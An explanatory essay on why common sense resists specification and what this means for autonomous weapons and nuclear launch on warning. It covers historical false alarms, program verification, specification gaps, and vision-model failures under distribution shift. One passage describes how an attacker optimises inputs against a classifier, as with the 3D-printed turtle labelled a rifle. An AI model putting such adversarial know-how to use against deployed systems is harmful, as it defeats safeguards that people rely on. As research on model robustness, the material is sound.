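# Why Common Sense Is Hard to Specify, and What That Means for Robots and Lethal Decisions

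## The argument and its terms

The argument from common sense is an argument against letting machines make certain decisions, above all decisions to kill. Its premises are that a robot is only as dependable as the rules, examples and tests people give it, and that human judgement of situations rests on knowledge nobody can fully write down. A machine will therefore sometimes do exactly what its makers specified and still do the wrong thing, and if that kills someone, nobody can undo it. Computer scientists raised the argument in the 1980s against automating the launch of nuclear weapons. Stronger and weaker forms of it now appear in the debate over weapons that choose their own targets.

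The computer scientist Henry Thompson set out an early and unusually complete version of the argument in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact had just installed missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets. Planners were interested in "launch on warning", the policy of firing one's own missiles once the other side's are on their way. Only computers seemed fast enough to make that decision, and the candidates were expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. Thompson argued that designers cannot list in advance every circumstance that bears on the decision, so there would always be another surprise like the alarm of 1960, when a radar station in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for a missile attack. He concluded that nobody should deploy such systems where human supervision cannot work.

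### Terms

In a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2012) described robots as machines that sense and act according to their programming. Most of the argument depends on what "programming" includes. A specification, in the broad sense, is everything people give a machine to determine what it should do: rules, objectives, training examples, instructions and acceptance tests. Other writers use the word more narrowly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a safety specification as a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) use "specification" to mean the task of conveying to a learning system what its designers want, and they focus on the objective function, the formula that training tries to satisfy.

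If "specification" covered only written rules, an engineer could escape the argument by training a machine instead. A broader definition includes the training examples, which can be wrong or incomplete like any other part of the specification. It also makes the argument harder to defend, since a large set of examples may convey things that no written rule contains.

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of things, people and purposes that people use without stating it. Davis and Marcus (2015) illustrate it with questions that sound silly, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Almost everyone answers these correctly, even though nobody teaches children the answers.

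Situational judgement means seeing which features of a particular situation matter and what they call for. Even someone who knows a great deal about desks and toys has to exercise it. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot that has to tidy a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. Most people would see at once that tidying does not include taking the car apart. They might take apart a few bricks that a toddler had stuck together, and if a bag hid half the car, they would move the bag and look.

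An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classifies weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop", such as a pistol, does nothing until a person acts. A weapon with a human "on the loop" does some things by itself, and a person can step in. An "out of the loop" weapon chooses and engages targets alone. The entry's example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. A commander can switch it off, but while it is on, the gun picks the targets. The definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't require intelligence. *Robots and Respect* describes a spectrum of lethal autonomy with the antipersonnel mine at one end and human beings at the other. The mine has about the shortest specification a weapon could have, which is to explode under enough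 pressure, so it works as specified even when the person who steps on it is a farmer.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

People call a machine reliable when it does what they specified or when it does what they wanted. Rudner and Toner use three terms to describe the difference. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, for instance that a robot move a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking anything. The "design specification" is what the designer puts into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The "revealed specification" is what the robot then does. A robot that follows the formula satisfies the engineer who wrote it, but the mug's owner cares whether the robot meets the ideal specification.

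The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how far the two can diverge. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson (2019) explains that the landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew to be normal. Following its requirements, the software treated the signals as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The craft crashed, although the legs had also met their requirements. Thompson gives a more everyday example, a billing program with the rule "subtract the units already paid for from the units used, then send a bill". The program sends a bill for £0.00 to a customer who has used no more units than they have paid for.

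### The argument in five steps

1. A machine can respond only to differences that its specification, directly or through training, leads it to register.
2. Human judgement draws on knowledge that people cannot fully write down.
3. So some situations will arise in which the machine works as specified and does the wrong thing.
4. When the act is killing, nobody can undo the error.
5. So people should not delegate the decision to a machine.

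Suppose a family tells its kitchen robot to clear the table after dinner. Under its specification, plates go into the dishwasher and leftover food goes into the bin. One guest has gone into the hall to take a phone call, leaving half her dinner on her plate, and the robot scrapes it into the bin. Its camera, arm and software are all working. Anyone else in the room would have noticed the napkin on her chair and the meat already cut into pieces, and known she was coming back. Nothing in the robot's specification connects these signs with clearing a table, so it treats an interrupted meal the same as a finished one.

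Each attempt to improve the rule leaves cases it handles badly. If the owner forbids the robot to throw away food that is still on a plate, it leaves bones and crusts on the table. If she makes an exception for scraps, the robot has to tell scraps from a small portion, which depends on who was eating and how hungry they were. If she tells it to wait until a diner has been gone for twenty minutes, it leaves every plate on the table when the party moves to the sofa, and it throws away the dinner of a doctor whose call lasts half an hour.

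Perhaps the rule should concern ownership. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) gives a robot a norm of this kind, "forbid trash if ownedBy any", and allows every action that no norm forbids. This protects a wallet on the table, provided the robot is confident enough that the norm applies to it. Ownership is less clear for a half-eaten dinner that the host cooked and the guest was eating. If the guest owns it, she presumably owns the bones too, and the robot can clear nothing. The household instructions in *CATWAY* (2026), a study of when robots should act on a command, use a vaguer rule that permits "authorised disposal" when "otherwise safe". That wording would cover the guest's plate, but the robot would have to make the judgement that the rule was meant to replace.

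The robot could also ask, as the one in *CATWAY* can. Sometimes asking is the only right course. For example, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) includes the instruction "Bring me my favorite snack" when several snacks are in view, and the robot cannot tell by looking which is the favourite. Asking is probably the best of these repairs, but it saves no work if the robot asks about every plate. To ask only about the doubtful plates, the robot must first recognise which ones are doubtful.

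The dinner is invented, but roboticists face the same difficulty in practice. *Tidy Up the Table* (2023) observes that people easily understand tidiness, but exact rules for it are hard to write, partly because the relevant factors can conflict. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) points out that "discard" may mean the garbage can, the recycling bin or the sink, depending on the object. *ADAPT* (2026) tests household agents on unstated conditions, such as a microwave already in use.

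Kwon and colleagues went furthest towards measuring what people want. They collected pictures of 308 objects on 70 cluttered surfaces and asked five people to choose the most appropriate of five ways to deal with each object. Their robot left the Lego car intact, kept an unopened can of yerba mate on the desk and threw away a browning, half-eaten banana. Throwing away the banana was sensible, but doing the same with the guest's dinner would have been wrong. The five people agreed with one another only 67% of the time on average. That complicates the third step, because where people disagree there may be no single preference for the machine to get wrong. The argument depends on cases in which nearly everyone would recognise the mistake, such as the interrupted dinner or the shooting of a child who is holding a toy.

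For some tasks, as a sceptic may point out, each repair surely does make failures rarer. Thompson concedes that the designers of a billing program will, after some trial and error, foresee most of the contexts in which it will be used. The kitchen example shows a pattern but does not prove that it always holds. Each new rule worked for the case that prompted it, but the owner could not tell from the rule how many cases remained.

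In the kitchen, such failures are tolerable. The host apologises, cooks something else and adds another rule, so the fourth step does not apply and the argument gives no reason to forbid kitchen robots. Thompson warned about systems that nobody can correct through the ordinary cycle of use, failure and modification, because after a nuclear exchange there would be no one left to fix the bug. After a single wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon, the engineers can still change the software, but they cannot bring back the victim. For most weapons, then, the fourth step is more a moral claim about who is harmed while the software is being debugged than a claim about engineering.

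### Three strengths of "cannot"

How much the argument proves depends on what "cannot" means in the second step. Thompson uses it in the strongest sense. He claims that a full description of the circumstances is impossible in principle, and that reliable automatic launch on warning will not come, "not now, not in five years, not ever". If he is right, a permanent prohibition is fitting wherever the unwritten knowledge matters and errors are irreparable, regardless of progress in engineering. But so strong a claim is harder to defend. A defender has to show that no finite body of rules, examples and tests could ever be enough, and explain how people acquire the knowledge when they also learn from a finite number of examples. Thompson does not make the strong claim throughout. When he sums up the conditions for his warning, he requires only that exhaustive description be "extremely difficult".

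That is the second strength, infeasibility in practice. Rudner and Toner come close to it when they write that existing ways of conveying complex aims are too costly or awkward for many uses and come without guarantees. Such a claim supports strict limits where situations are open-ended and looser ones where they are few and well understood. *[LINKS] Killer Robots and Theories of Truth*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, relays one such limit from the blog Conscious Entities, which is that killer robots should not be used on missions that are unpredictable or that may require background understanding. A commenter replied that war is never predictable, and that an enemy who knew of the weakness would try to exploit it. If the commenter is right, practical difficulty alone rules out killer robots in most combat, though perhaps not a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles.

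The weakest claim is that nobody has managed to specify common sense yet. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of this "not yet" argument in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He refused to supply Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons because today's systems are "simply not reliable enough", but he allowed that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the department on improving their reliability. An argument of this kind supports a pause, along with tests for deciding when to end it.

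The same evidence affects the three claims differently. If a robot cleared tables in many different homes for a year without a serious mistake, "not yet" would be false for that task and "infeasible in practice" would look doubtful, but someone who holds the impossibility claim could still expect the robot to fail in some unforeseen situation. A blunder by a present-day machine supports only the weakest claim, "not yet", so people who cite such blunders in favour of a permanent ban need a further argument.

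### Two lines of reply

One reply accepts the second step but denies that the third follows, because machines may learn from examples what people struggle to state as rules. Michał Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, noted that networks working by statistical association might avoid difficulties faced by programs built on symbols and rules, but he called sophisticated programs of that type a promissory note. Engineers have since delivered much of what was promised. In *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), a user tells a robot only to clean the table according to what it observes. The robot puts a loose grape and an ear of corn into a tray that already holds fruit and vegetables, and a sandwich and a chicken leg into the basket with the bread, though no one has given it a rule about either. When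 asked for all the vegetables, it also puts a plastic carrot into the tray. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the user meant, which the instruction does not make clear.

The other reply is that people are unreliable too. Klincewicz reports the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that soldiers become exhausted or disturbed and sometimes act outside the chain of command, and that robots with software to check each attack against the laws of war could commit fewer crimes. *Warfare* adds research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Someone who gives this reply can accept everything up to the fourth step. A soldier's mistaken killing is as irreversible as a machine's, so irreversibility alone is no reason to prefer the soldier. Anyone who defends the fifth step has to show either that machines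 would make more or worse mistakes, or that leaving such a decision to a machine is wrong even when it makes fewer. The roboticist Noel Sharkey's doubts about machines' ability to tell civilians from combatants suggest the first.

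## Why a program can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. NORAD, the North American air defence command, received the warning with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent (Borning, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, 1987). The radar had detected the rising moon, which no one had considered when writing the requirements.

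The officers who met to assess the threat had reasons for doubt that did not come from the radar. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) lists them in *The Limits of Correctness*: international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. According to Thompson, the Canadian air marshal in command took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. Borning says that a missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive and that the radars could detect it about halfway through its flight, so real warheads would have been landing at about the time the air marshal finished checking.

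### Program, model and world

Smith asked whether a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented the alarm. Over the previous decade, the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that programs are correct. Smith thought that even if such proofs worked, they should not make people feel safer about computers that launched missiles on warning.

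Before anyone can write a program, Smith argues, they have to decide how to describe the problem. The designers of a machine that gives patients drugs might treat the rate of absorption as proportional to body weight, or calculate it from weight, age and sex. They will leave out details they consider irrelevant, such as the patient's taste in music. Smith calls this simplified description a model, and the program can use only what the model includes. The designers of automatic traffic lights model traffic as lumps of metal, because the detectors under the road sense metal. A bicycle often contains too little metal to trigger them, so the cyclist is left waiting at a red light. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the cross traffic got a green light, because the designers had assumed that vehicles would cross faster.

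Better designers could have allowed for bicycles and tractors, but they would still have left other things out. A model that included everything would be as unmanageable as the world itself, and Smith thinks human thought also depends on leaving things out. But although a machine chooses an action based on only a few features, the action affects the whole object or person. The drug, for example, goes into the whole patient, including everything the designers ignored.

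A proof of correctness covers only the program and the model. Smith uses "specification" to mean only a formal description of the required behaviour, written in terms of the model. For a milk round, the specification might require one delivery to each shop by the shortest route, while the program would list the turns to take. The proof shows that anything that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Since people write both in terms of the same model, anything they left out of the model will be missing from both. Smith would replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

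His simplest example is a program for factoring numbers. The specification is that, given a number C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14, whose product is also 14. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 would rule out that answer, but somebody would still have to decide what the program should do with 13, which isn't the product of two such numbers.

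Smith doubts that repairs to a specification ever end for a refrigerator, as they soon do in arithmetic. Suppose a company orders a refrigerator and wants a contract strict enough that any refrigerator meeting it would be satisfactory. The contract specifies a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum of 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. These terms don't exclude a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or hurls projectiles across the kitchen. They are also too strict, since a good refrigerator violates the temperature clause when someone unplugs it or puts a hot toaster inside. People manage with such contracts because they read them with common sense, which computers in 1985 did not have.

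A proof can't show how well a model fits the world, and Smith says that nobody has a theory of that relationship at all. The failure at Thule came from a mismatch between the model and the world. If someone had proved the warning program correct, the proof would have shown only that the program met a specification that left out the moon.

### Thompson's moonrise

Thompson draws a stronger conclusion from the same alarm. He grants that engineers may one day build sound hardware and write software that conforms exactly to its specification, but the specification would still leave out circumstances that matter. Designers of the program that sent bills for £0.00 only had to describe simple things such as account balances and units used, whereas designers of a warning system have to describe infrared readings and oscilloscope signals, which nobody can interpret without knowing the context.

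Thompson's larger-scale example is the blackout of 1965. By his account, all the computers that monitored and controlled the power grid in the northeastern United States and nearby parts of Canada worked exactly to specification, but their designers had not foreseen one combination of generator problems. When it occurred, the computers applied rules that did not fit, which caused more unforeseen problems, and so on until the grid was, in his words, "a shambles".

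Simulation can usefully show that a program mishandles a situation its designers foresaw. Situations they did not foresee come to light only in use, when it may be too late, because whoever writes the simulation works from the same list of circumstances as whoever wrote the specification. If nobody has thought of the moon, for example, the simulation will not include it.

Thompson therefore sets two conditions for refusing to let a machine decide without supervision. The task must be so complex and sensitive to context that describing it exhaustively is extremely difficult, and the usual cycle of use, failure and modification must be unable to correct the resulting mistakes. Launch on warning meets both conditions. Thompson thinks safety systems for nuclear reactors do too, and his "not ever" also applies to them.

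The two conditions do not justify "not ever". Something extremely difficult may still be possible, and whether engineers can correct a system depends partly on how they use it. The early-warning network could go through the usual cycle because its warnings went to officers rather than directly to the missiles. An automatic launcher could go through a version of that cycle if engineers disconnected it from the missiles, ran it for years and counted the times it would have fired. Borning concedes that routine operation quickly reveals faults like the moonrise. But these systems also have to work in a crisis, with both sides on high alert and each reacting to the other's preparations, and nobody can stage a series of crises to test them. When he wrote, the United States had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level of its alert procedure. Even if a disconnected launcher behaved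 perfectly through decades of peace, engineers would still know little about what it would do in a crisis.

The reactor is a weaker example. A control system that cannot interpret its readings can usually shut the reactor down, losing some electricity. Designers still have to worry about dangerous faults that look normal, but they do not have to describe every harmless anomaly. Advocates of launch on warning believed that holding fire was not a similarly safe fallback, because missiles left in their silos might be destroyed.

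Thompson also derives "not ever" from the limits of rule-based expert systems, so the claim needs further argument before it applies to machines that learn from examples. But the reasoning still supports the view that people have no good grounds for trusting a system nobody can test in the conditions that matter, even if it would have worked.

### Requirements that nobody could know

David Parnas came to much the same view of another project. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence system that would shoot down ballistic missiles in flight, and the Pentagon set up a panel on the computing the system would need. Parnas, who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, resigned from the panel in June 1985. He explained why in essays published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

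The designers at Thule could have learned about the moon from an almanac, but Parnas was concerned with facts that designers could not have learned in advance, however careful they were. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, and its designers could not be certain of the characteristics of either before the battle. The enemy might change them on the day. The designers also could not know which of their own computers, sensors and communication links would survive the attack.

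In Parnas's experience, engineers find it easy to settle the requirements in advance only when they have built a similar system before. Otherwise they often don't know what to ask for until they can try the system out. Military software became reliable through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war would be over too quickly for anyone to make such repairs.

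Proving the software correct could not make up for the missing experience. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, whereas Borning cites an official estimate of 6 to 10 million lines for the missile defence. Better methods of proof might narrow that gap, but there was also no trustworthy specification to prove the software against, and better methods would not supply one. Parnas trusted expert systems even less than ordinary programs, because their makers add a rule whenever they meet a case that the old rules do not cover. A family might train its kitchen robot this way. Parnas objected that programs built this way are hard to understand and that nobody can predict when they will fail.

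His argument is narrower than Thompson's and better supported. It applies only when the opponent can keep secrets and nobody can rehearse the battle, and under those conditions it does not depend on the state of computer science. Many smaller weapons also face opponents who try to deceive them, but their users can test them more realistically and repair them between engagements.

### The evidence from accidents

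Nobody has tried automatic launch on warning, so evidence that specifications cause harm in practice has to come from ordinary engineering. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson, who had by then worked on software and safety for nearly forty years, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". None of the hundreds of accidents she had seen came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were themselves correct, complete and safe. The Mars Polar Lander, which shut off its engines too early, fits this pattern, as does the Ariane 5 rocket. Its makers reused navigation software that had been safe in the Ariane 4 but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite in the new rocket.

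Leveson's claim depends heavily on what "complete" means. After almost any accident, an investigator can name a requirement that would have prevented it and conclude that the requirements were incomplete. Borning describes an error that is hard to classify. In 1979 the operators of five nuclear reactors shut them down after someone found an error in the program that predicted how well the reactors would withstand earthquakes. Part of the program should have added the absolute values of a set of numbers, but it added the numbers themselves, so positive and negative values cancelled out. Borning could not say whether the specification or the program was wrong, because there was probably no separate specification.

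Programmers also make plain mistakes. A timing error delayed the first launch of the space shuttle. It had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing, and programmers had introduced it while fixing an earlier error. "Virtually all" may therefore overstate the share of accidents that better programming could not have prevented. But even if the true share were only a large majority, a perfect method for proving programs correct would not prevent most of these accidents.

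### What verification and better requirements can do

Verification removes many errors that testing alone would miss. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) calculate that a program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible paths. A computer that tried a billion paths a second would need tens of trillions of years to try them all, whereas a proof can cover every path at once. Symons and Horner argue that no method will work for all software, but they credit model checking, the most widely used formal approach, with impressive practical results. Smith also values the attempt at proof, because it forces programmers to spell out their assumptions, and they often notice bugs while doing so.

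In *Limiting Program Verification*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1996) thinks Smith gives verification too little credit. Ladkin writes that he would certainly sleep more easily if someone really had proved the missile systems correct. He denies that every program rests on a simplified model of the world, like the scale model of an aircraft that engineers test in a wind tunnel. For some mathematical programs, the specification can state exactly what people want.

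Leaving something out also doesn't have to distort the rest. "My jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions its size. Ladkin adds an argument that goes back to Bishop Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. If people could know the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled it. They evidently can, at least sometimes, so they must have some access to the world itself and could put what they find there directly into a specification.

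Ladkin shows that Smith's conclusion is too general, because some programs can be proved to do what people want. But his clearest examples come from mathematics, and he allows that it may not be possible to determine precisely how well a missile-warning system matches what its users intend. His point about the jacket is also less helpful when someone has to act on the description. A customer who orders the jacket knowing only that it is red may find that it doesn't fit. Similarly, a description of a radar echo can be true of both a missile and the moon, and the officer who has to respond needs to know which one caused the echo.

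A more practical reply is that engineers can write better requirements. Leveson herself recommends this, and wants them to analyse the whole system, including the people and organisations that control it. In a letter about her column, Jackson, Millett and colleagues say engineers should let safety requirements shape the design from the start, and build the system so that they can give a reasoned argument for its safety.

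Designers can need much less foresight if they start from the harm they want to avoid. The engineers of the Mars lander could have forbidden the software to shut off the engines high above the ground. That rule would have protected the craft from false touchdown signals of any origin, including ones the engineers had never imagined. It works because instruments can measure height. The corresponding rule for launch on warning is to fire only if the attack is real, which no instrument can measure. The officers had to make that judgement about Thule, and the designers would still have to specify how to make it.

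### People's models are partial too

Smith says that if it is alarming for a machine to decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe, it should be alarming for a person to do so, for much the same reasons. According to Leveson, people and computers often act unsafely for the same reason, which is that they have a wrong model of what they are controlling. For instance, a driver may not see a pedestrian, or the controller of a weapon may mistake friendly troops for the enemy.

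People can also piece together a false alarm with little help from a computer. Borning relates that one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Russian fleet on the move. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the combination might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on exercise.

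Still, the officers who assessed the Thule warning could use a fact from outside the warning system's model, Khrushchev's visit to New York, and nobody had needed to tell them beforehand that it would matter. Officers caught a different kind of error on 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip put random digits into the messages that reported the number of incoming missiles. They did not yet know that a chip had failed, but they cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds, partly because the numbers followed no logical pattern and the displays at different command posts did not match. An engineer could and should afterwards write a rule to compare the displays, but the officers had noticed the discrepancy without one.

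Both alarms came in relatively calm times. Borning expects that in a crisis officers would be less ready to blame the computer and would have less time to think. His evidence favours human judgement only when people have a few minutes to use it, which is why Smith suggests that negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

Smith also points out that societies do not expect people to follow instructions literally. A soldier who murders women and children can face a court martial even if he was obeying orders, because everyone knows that orders are incomplete and expects him to interpret them. People rely on his experience and responsibility to handle situations that his instructors did not foresee. Smith objects to building these qualities into a machine because even people who sometimes act responsibly cannot say what responsibility consists of, though he does not say that a machine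 could never have them.

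## Perception: recognising what nobody can fully describe

People can recognise other things besides responsibility without being able to say what they consist of. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but hardly anyone can explain how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used this example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) to argue that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit.

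Polanyi also noted, though people who cite him often leave this out, that the police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features to assemble into a fair likeness of a suspect. A witness who could not describe a face could still convey much of what they knew about it by choosing among examples. So Polanyi's point counts against written descriptions, but it leaves open whether people can pass on the same knowledge in another way.

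Computer scientists at first expected vision to be easy. In 1966 a group at MIT asked its summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He argued that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how. Abstract reasoning is recent, slow and partly conscious, which makes it easier to write down as a series of steps. His observation about what is hard to program is now known as Moravec's paradox, though he expected machines to catch up as computers became more powerful.

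### Defining a chair

Suppose an engineer has to write a rule for a robot to recognise chairs. She starts with four legs, a seat and a back. But an office chair stands on a single column, and a beanbag has no legs. If she drops the legs and the back, the rule also includes coffee tables and doorsteps. She might instead define a chair as something made for one person to sit on. That is closer to what people mean, but it includes bicycle saddles and toilets, and a camera cannot measure what an object was made for.

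Even a perfect definition of a chair in words would not be enough, because the robot must first find the legs and seat in an image. A colour photograph a thousand pixels wide and a thousand high is a list of three million numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. No fixed group of those numbers stands for a leg. If someone turns the chair, switches on a lamp or pushes the chair halfway under a table, most of the numbers change. The engineer would need a second definition, of "leg" in terms of brightness, and it would have the same problems as the first.

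A rule for recognising people works no better. "Upright, with a head above two arms and two legs" leaves out anyone asleep in bed or sitting behind a desk, and it includes statues and mannequins.

Decades of attempts to write a definition produced nothing that worked on ordinary photographs, though this doesn't prove that a definition is impossible in principle. Researchers did build useful detectors for faces and pedestrians in the 2000s, but they wrote descriptions only of simple features, such as edges and contrasts between light and dark patches, and used training to find which of these mattered.

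### Learning from labelled pictures

A vision system that learns from examples doesn't need a definition of each thing it recognises. In the best-known approach, engineers start with a large set of photographs that people have labelled, such as the ImageNet competition's set of about 1.2 million in a thousand categories. They also need a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the pixel values of a photograph, the network returns a probability for each label.

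They then measure the error. A common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the picture shows a chair and the network gave "chair" a probability of 1, the error is 0. At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. The training program calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the average error, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. If *L* is the average error, *w* a parameter and *η* a small step size, the new value is *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*. The program repeats this many thousands of times. The engineers then stop changing the parameters and can test the resulting classifier on photographs it was not trained on.

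In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition with a network of this kind. Each program could suggest five labels per picture, and theirs left out the right one 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most researchers in the field soon stopped designing visual features by hand.

This success weakens the second step of the argument from common sense. Nobody wrote down what a chair looks like, but the people who labelled the pictures conveyed it, much as Polanyi's witnesses did. The labelled pictures are still a specification in the broad sense, and a classifier meets it by making few errors on similar pictures. It can do so using any regularity that separates the chairs from everything else. If every chair in the collection stands on a floor beside a table, a classifier that detects tables may score as well as one that detects chairs.

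### What the labels leave open

Classifiers do pick up such cues. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues took photographs from nine broad ImageNet groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. They cut out the main object and pasted it onto other backgrounds. With the most misleading background they could find for each object, classifiers were wrong up to 87.5% of the time, even though they could recognise the object itself. More accurate classifiers relied on backgrounds less. Using the background is reasonable, since a shape in a field probably is a cow, and people use such clues too, but it leads to mistakes when an object turns up somewhere unusual.

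Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. To measure its effect, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built ObjectNet (2019), a collection of photographs of household objects. They asked people to take the photographs at home, in particular rooms and with the objects in particular positions and at particular angles, so that some chairs were shown on their sides or from behind. Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet's test pictures.

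Two years later OpenAI published CLIP, a system trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older classifier both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and the older classifier scored 32.6%. So broader training can remove much of the damage from distribution shift. But an engineer who had only the ImageNet scores would have had no reason to prefer CLIP, even though the older classifier failed on two-thirds of the ObjectNet photographs.

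An opponent can also search for pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower its error on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can instead keep the parameters fixed and adjust a picture to raise the error. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues did this for a solid object. They computed a shell pattern for a model turtle that would mislead a classifier from many angles and distances and under different lighting, then 3D-printed the turtle. People still see a turtle with an odd shell, but the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and recognised it as a turtle in 2.

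That attack required detailed knowledge of the classifier, which an enemy may not have. Still, the people who labelled the training pictures took for granted that a turtle with a strange pattern is not a rifle, and their labels did not convey it.

### Altered pictures of familiar things

The systems in those experiments are now old. Most current ones are vision-language models, which learn from enormous quantities of pictures and text and can answer questions about an image in ordinary sentences. They recognise far more than the ImageNet classifiers did, so researchers now test them with pictures in which a familiar thing differs from normal in one visible way.

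*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on edited pictures of animals, logos, flags and board games. For instance, the models had to count the legs on a bird that had been given a third leg, or the stripes on an Adidas shoe that had been given a fourth. They had answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, which also included optical illusions and patterned grids, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and on the three-legged birds about 1%. About three-quarters of all their answers were the ones that would normally have been right.

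*CounterCount* (2026), a newer test by Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, compares people with more recent models. It uses 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an altered number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. People saw each picture for a few seconds and chose the number of parts from four options. Their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

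Of the models' wrong answers, 77% were the usual number for that animal or object, whereas simple miscounting would have produced scattered errors. The models did worst when the researchers had removed something, giving the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers had added parts. That would matter for a weapon that has to notice when something is missing, such as when a soldier no longer has a rifle.

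This seems to happen because a model recognises the subject and then answers from what it has learned about such subjects. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. When Vo and colleagues masked the background, it rose by 21.09 points. Alzahrani and colleagues also report that the models' internal activity often contained parts of the right answer, but that the models attended less to the relevant region when they answered wrongly.

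Warnings and closer views help somewhat. Telling the models that some pictures had been altered raised their average on *CounterCount* to 53.8%. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models enlarged views of the part in question. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several openly available models gained nothing or got worse. Without the enlarged views, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original pictures and 46.7% on altered ones. The drop is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers reminded the models of the usual fact before asking.

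*CounterCount* also has limits. It switched off step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Switching it on for four of the openly available models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average, but the four did not include GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5. Vo and colleagues found that more reasoning helped until accuracy reached about 40%, and beyond that, longer reasoning went with worse answers. A better model could overturn these results next year, so they support only the "not yet" claim.

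A model that answers "two legs" whenever it recognises a bird will be right about almost every bird it meets and will score well on any test that uses normal pictures. Some people may therefore regard a question about a three-legged bird as unfair. The habit does harm only in exceptional cases, but those are the ones Thompson worried about, and a designer who relies on average scores will not learn how the machine handles them.

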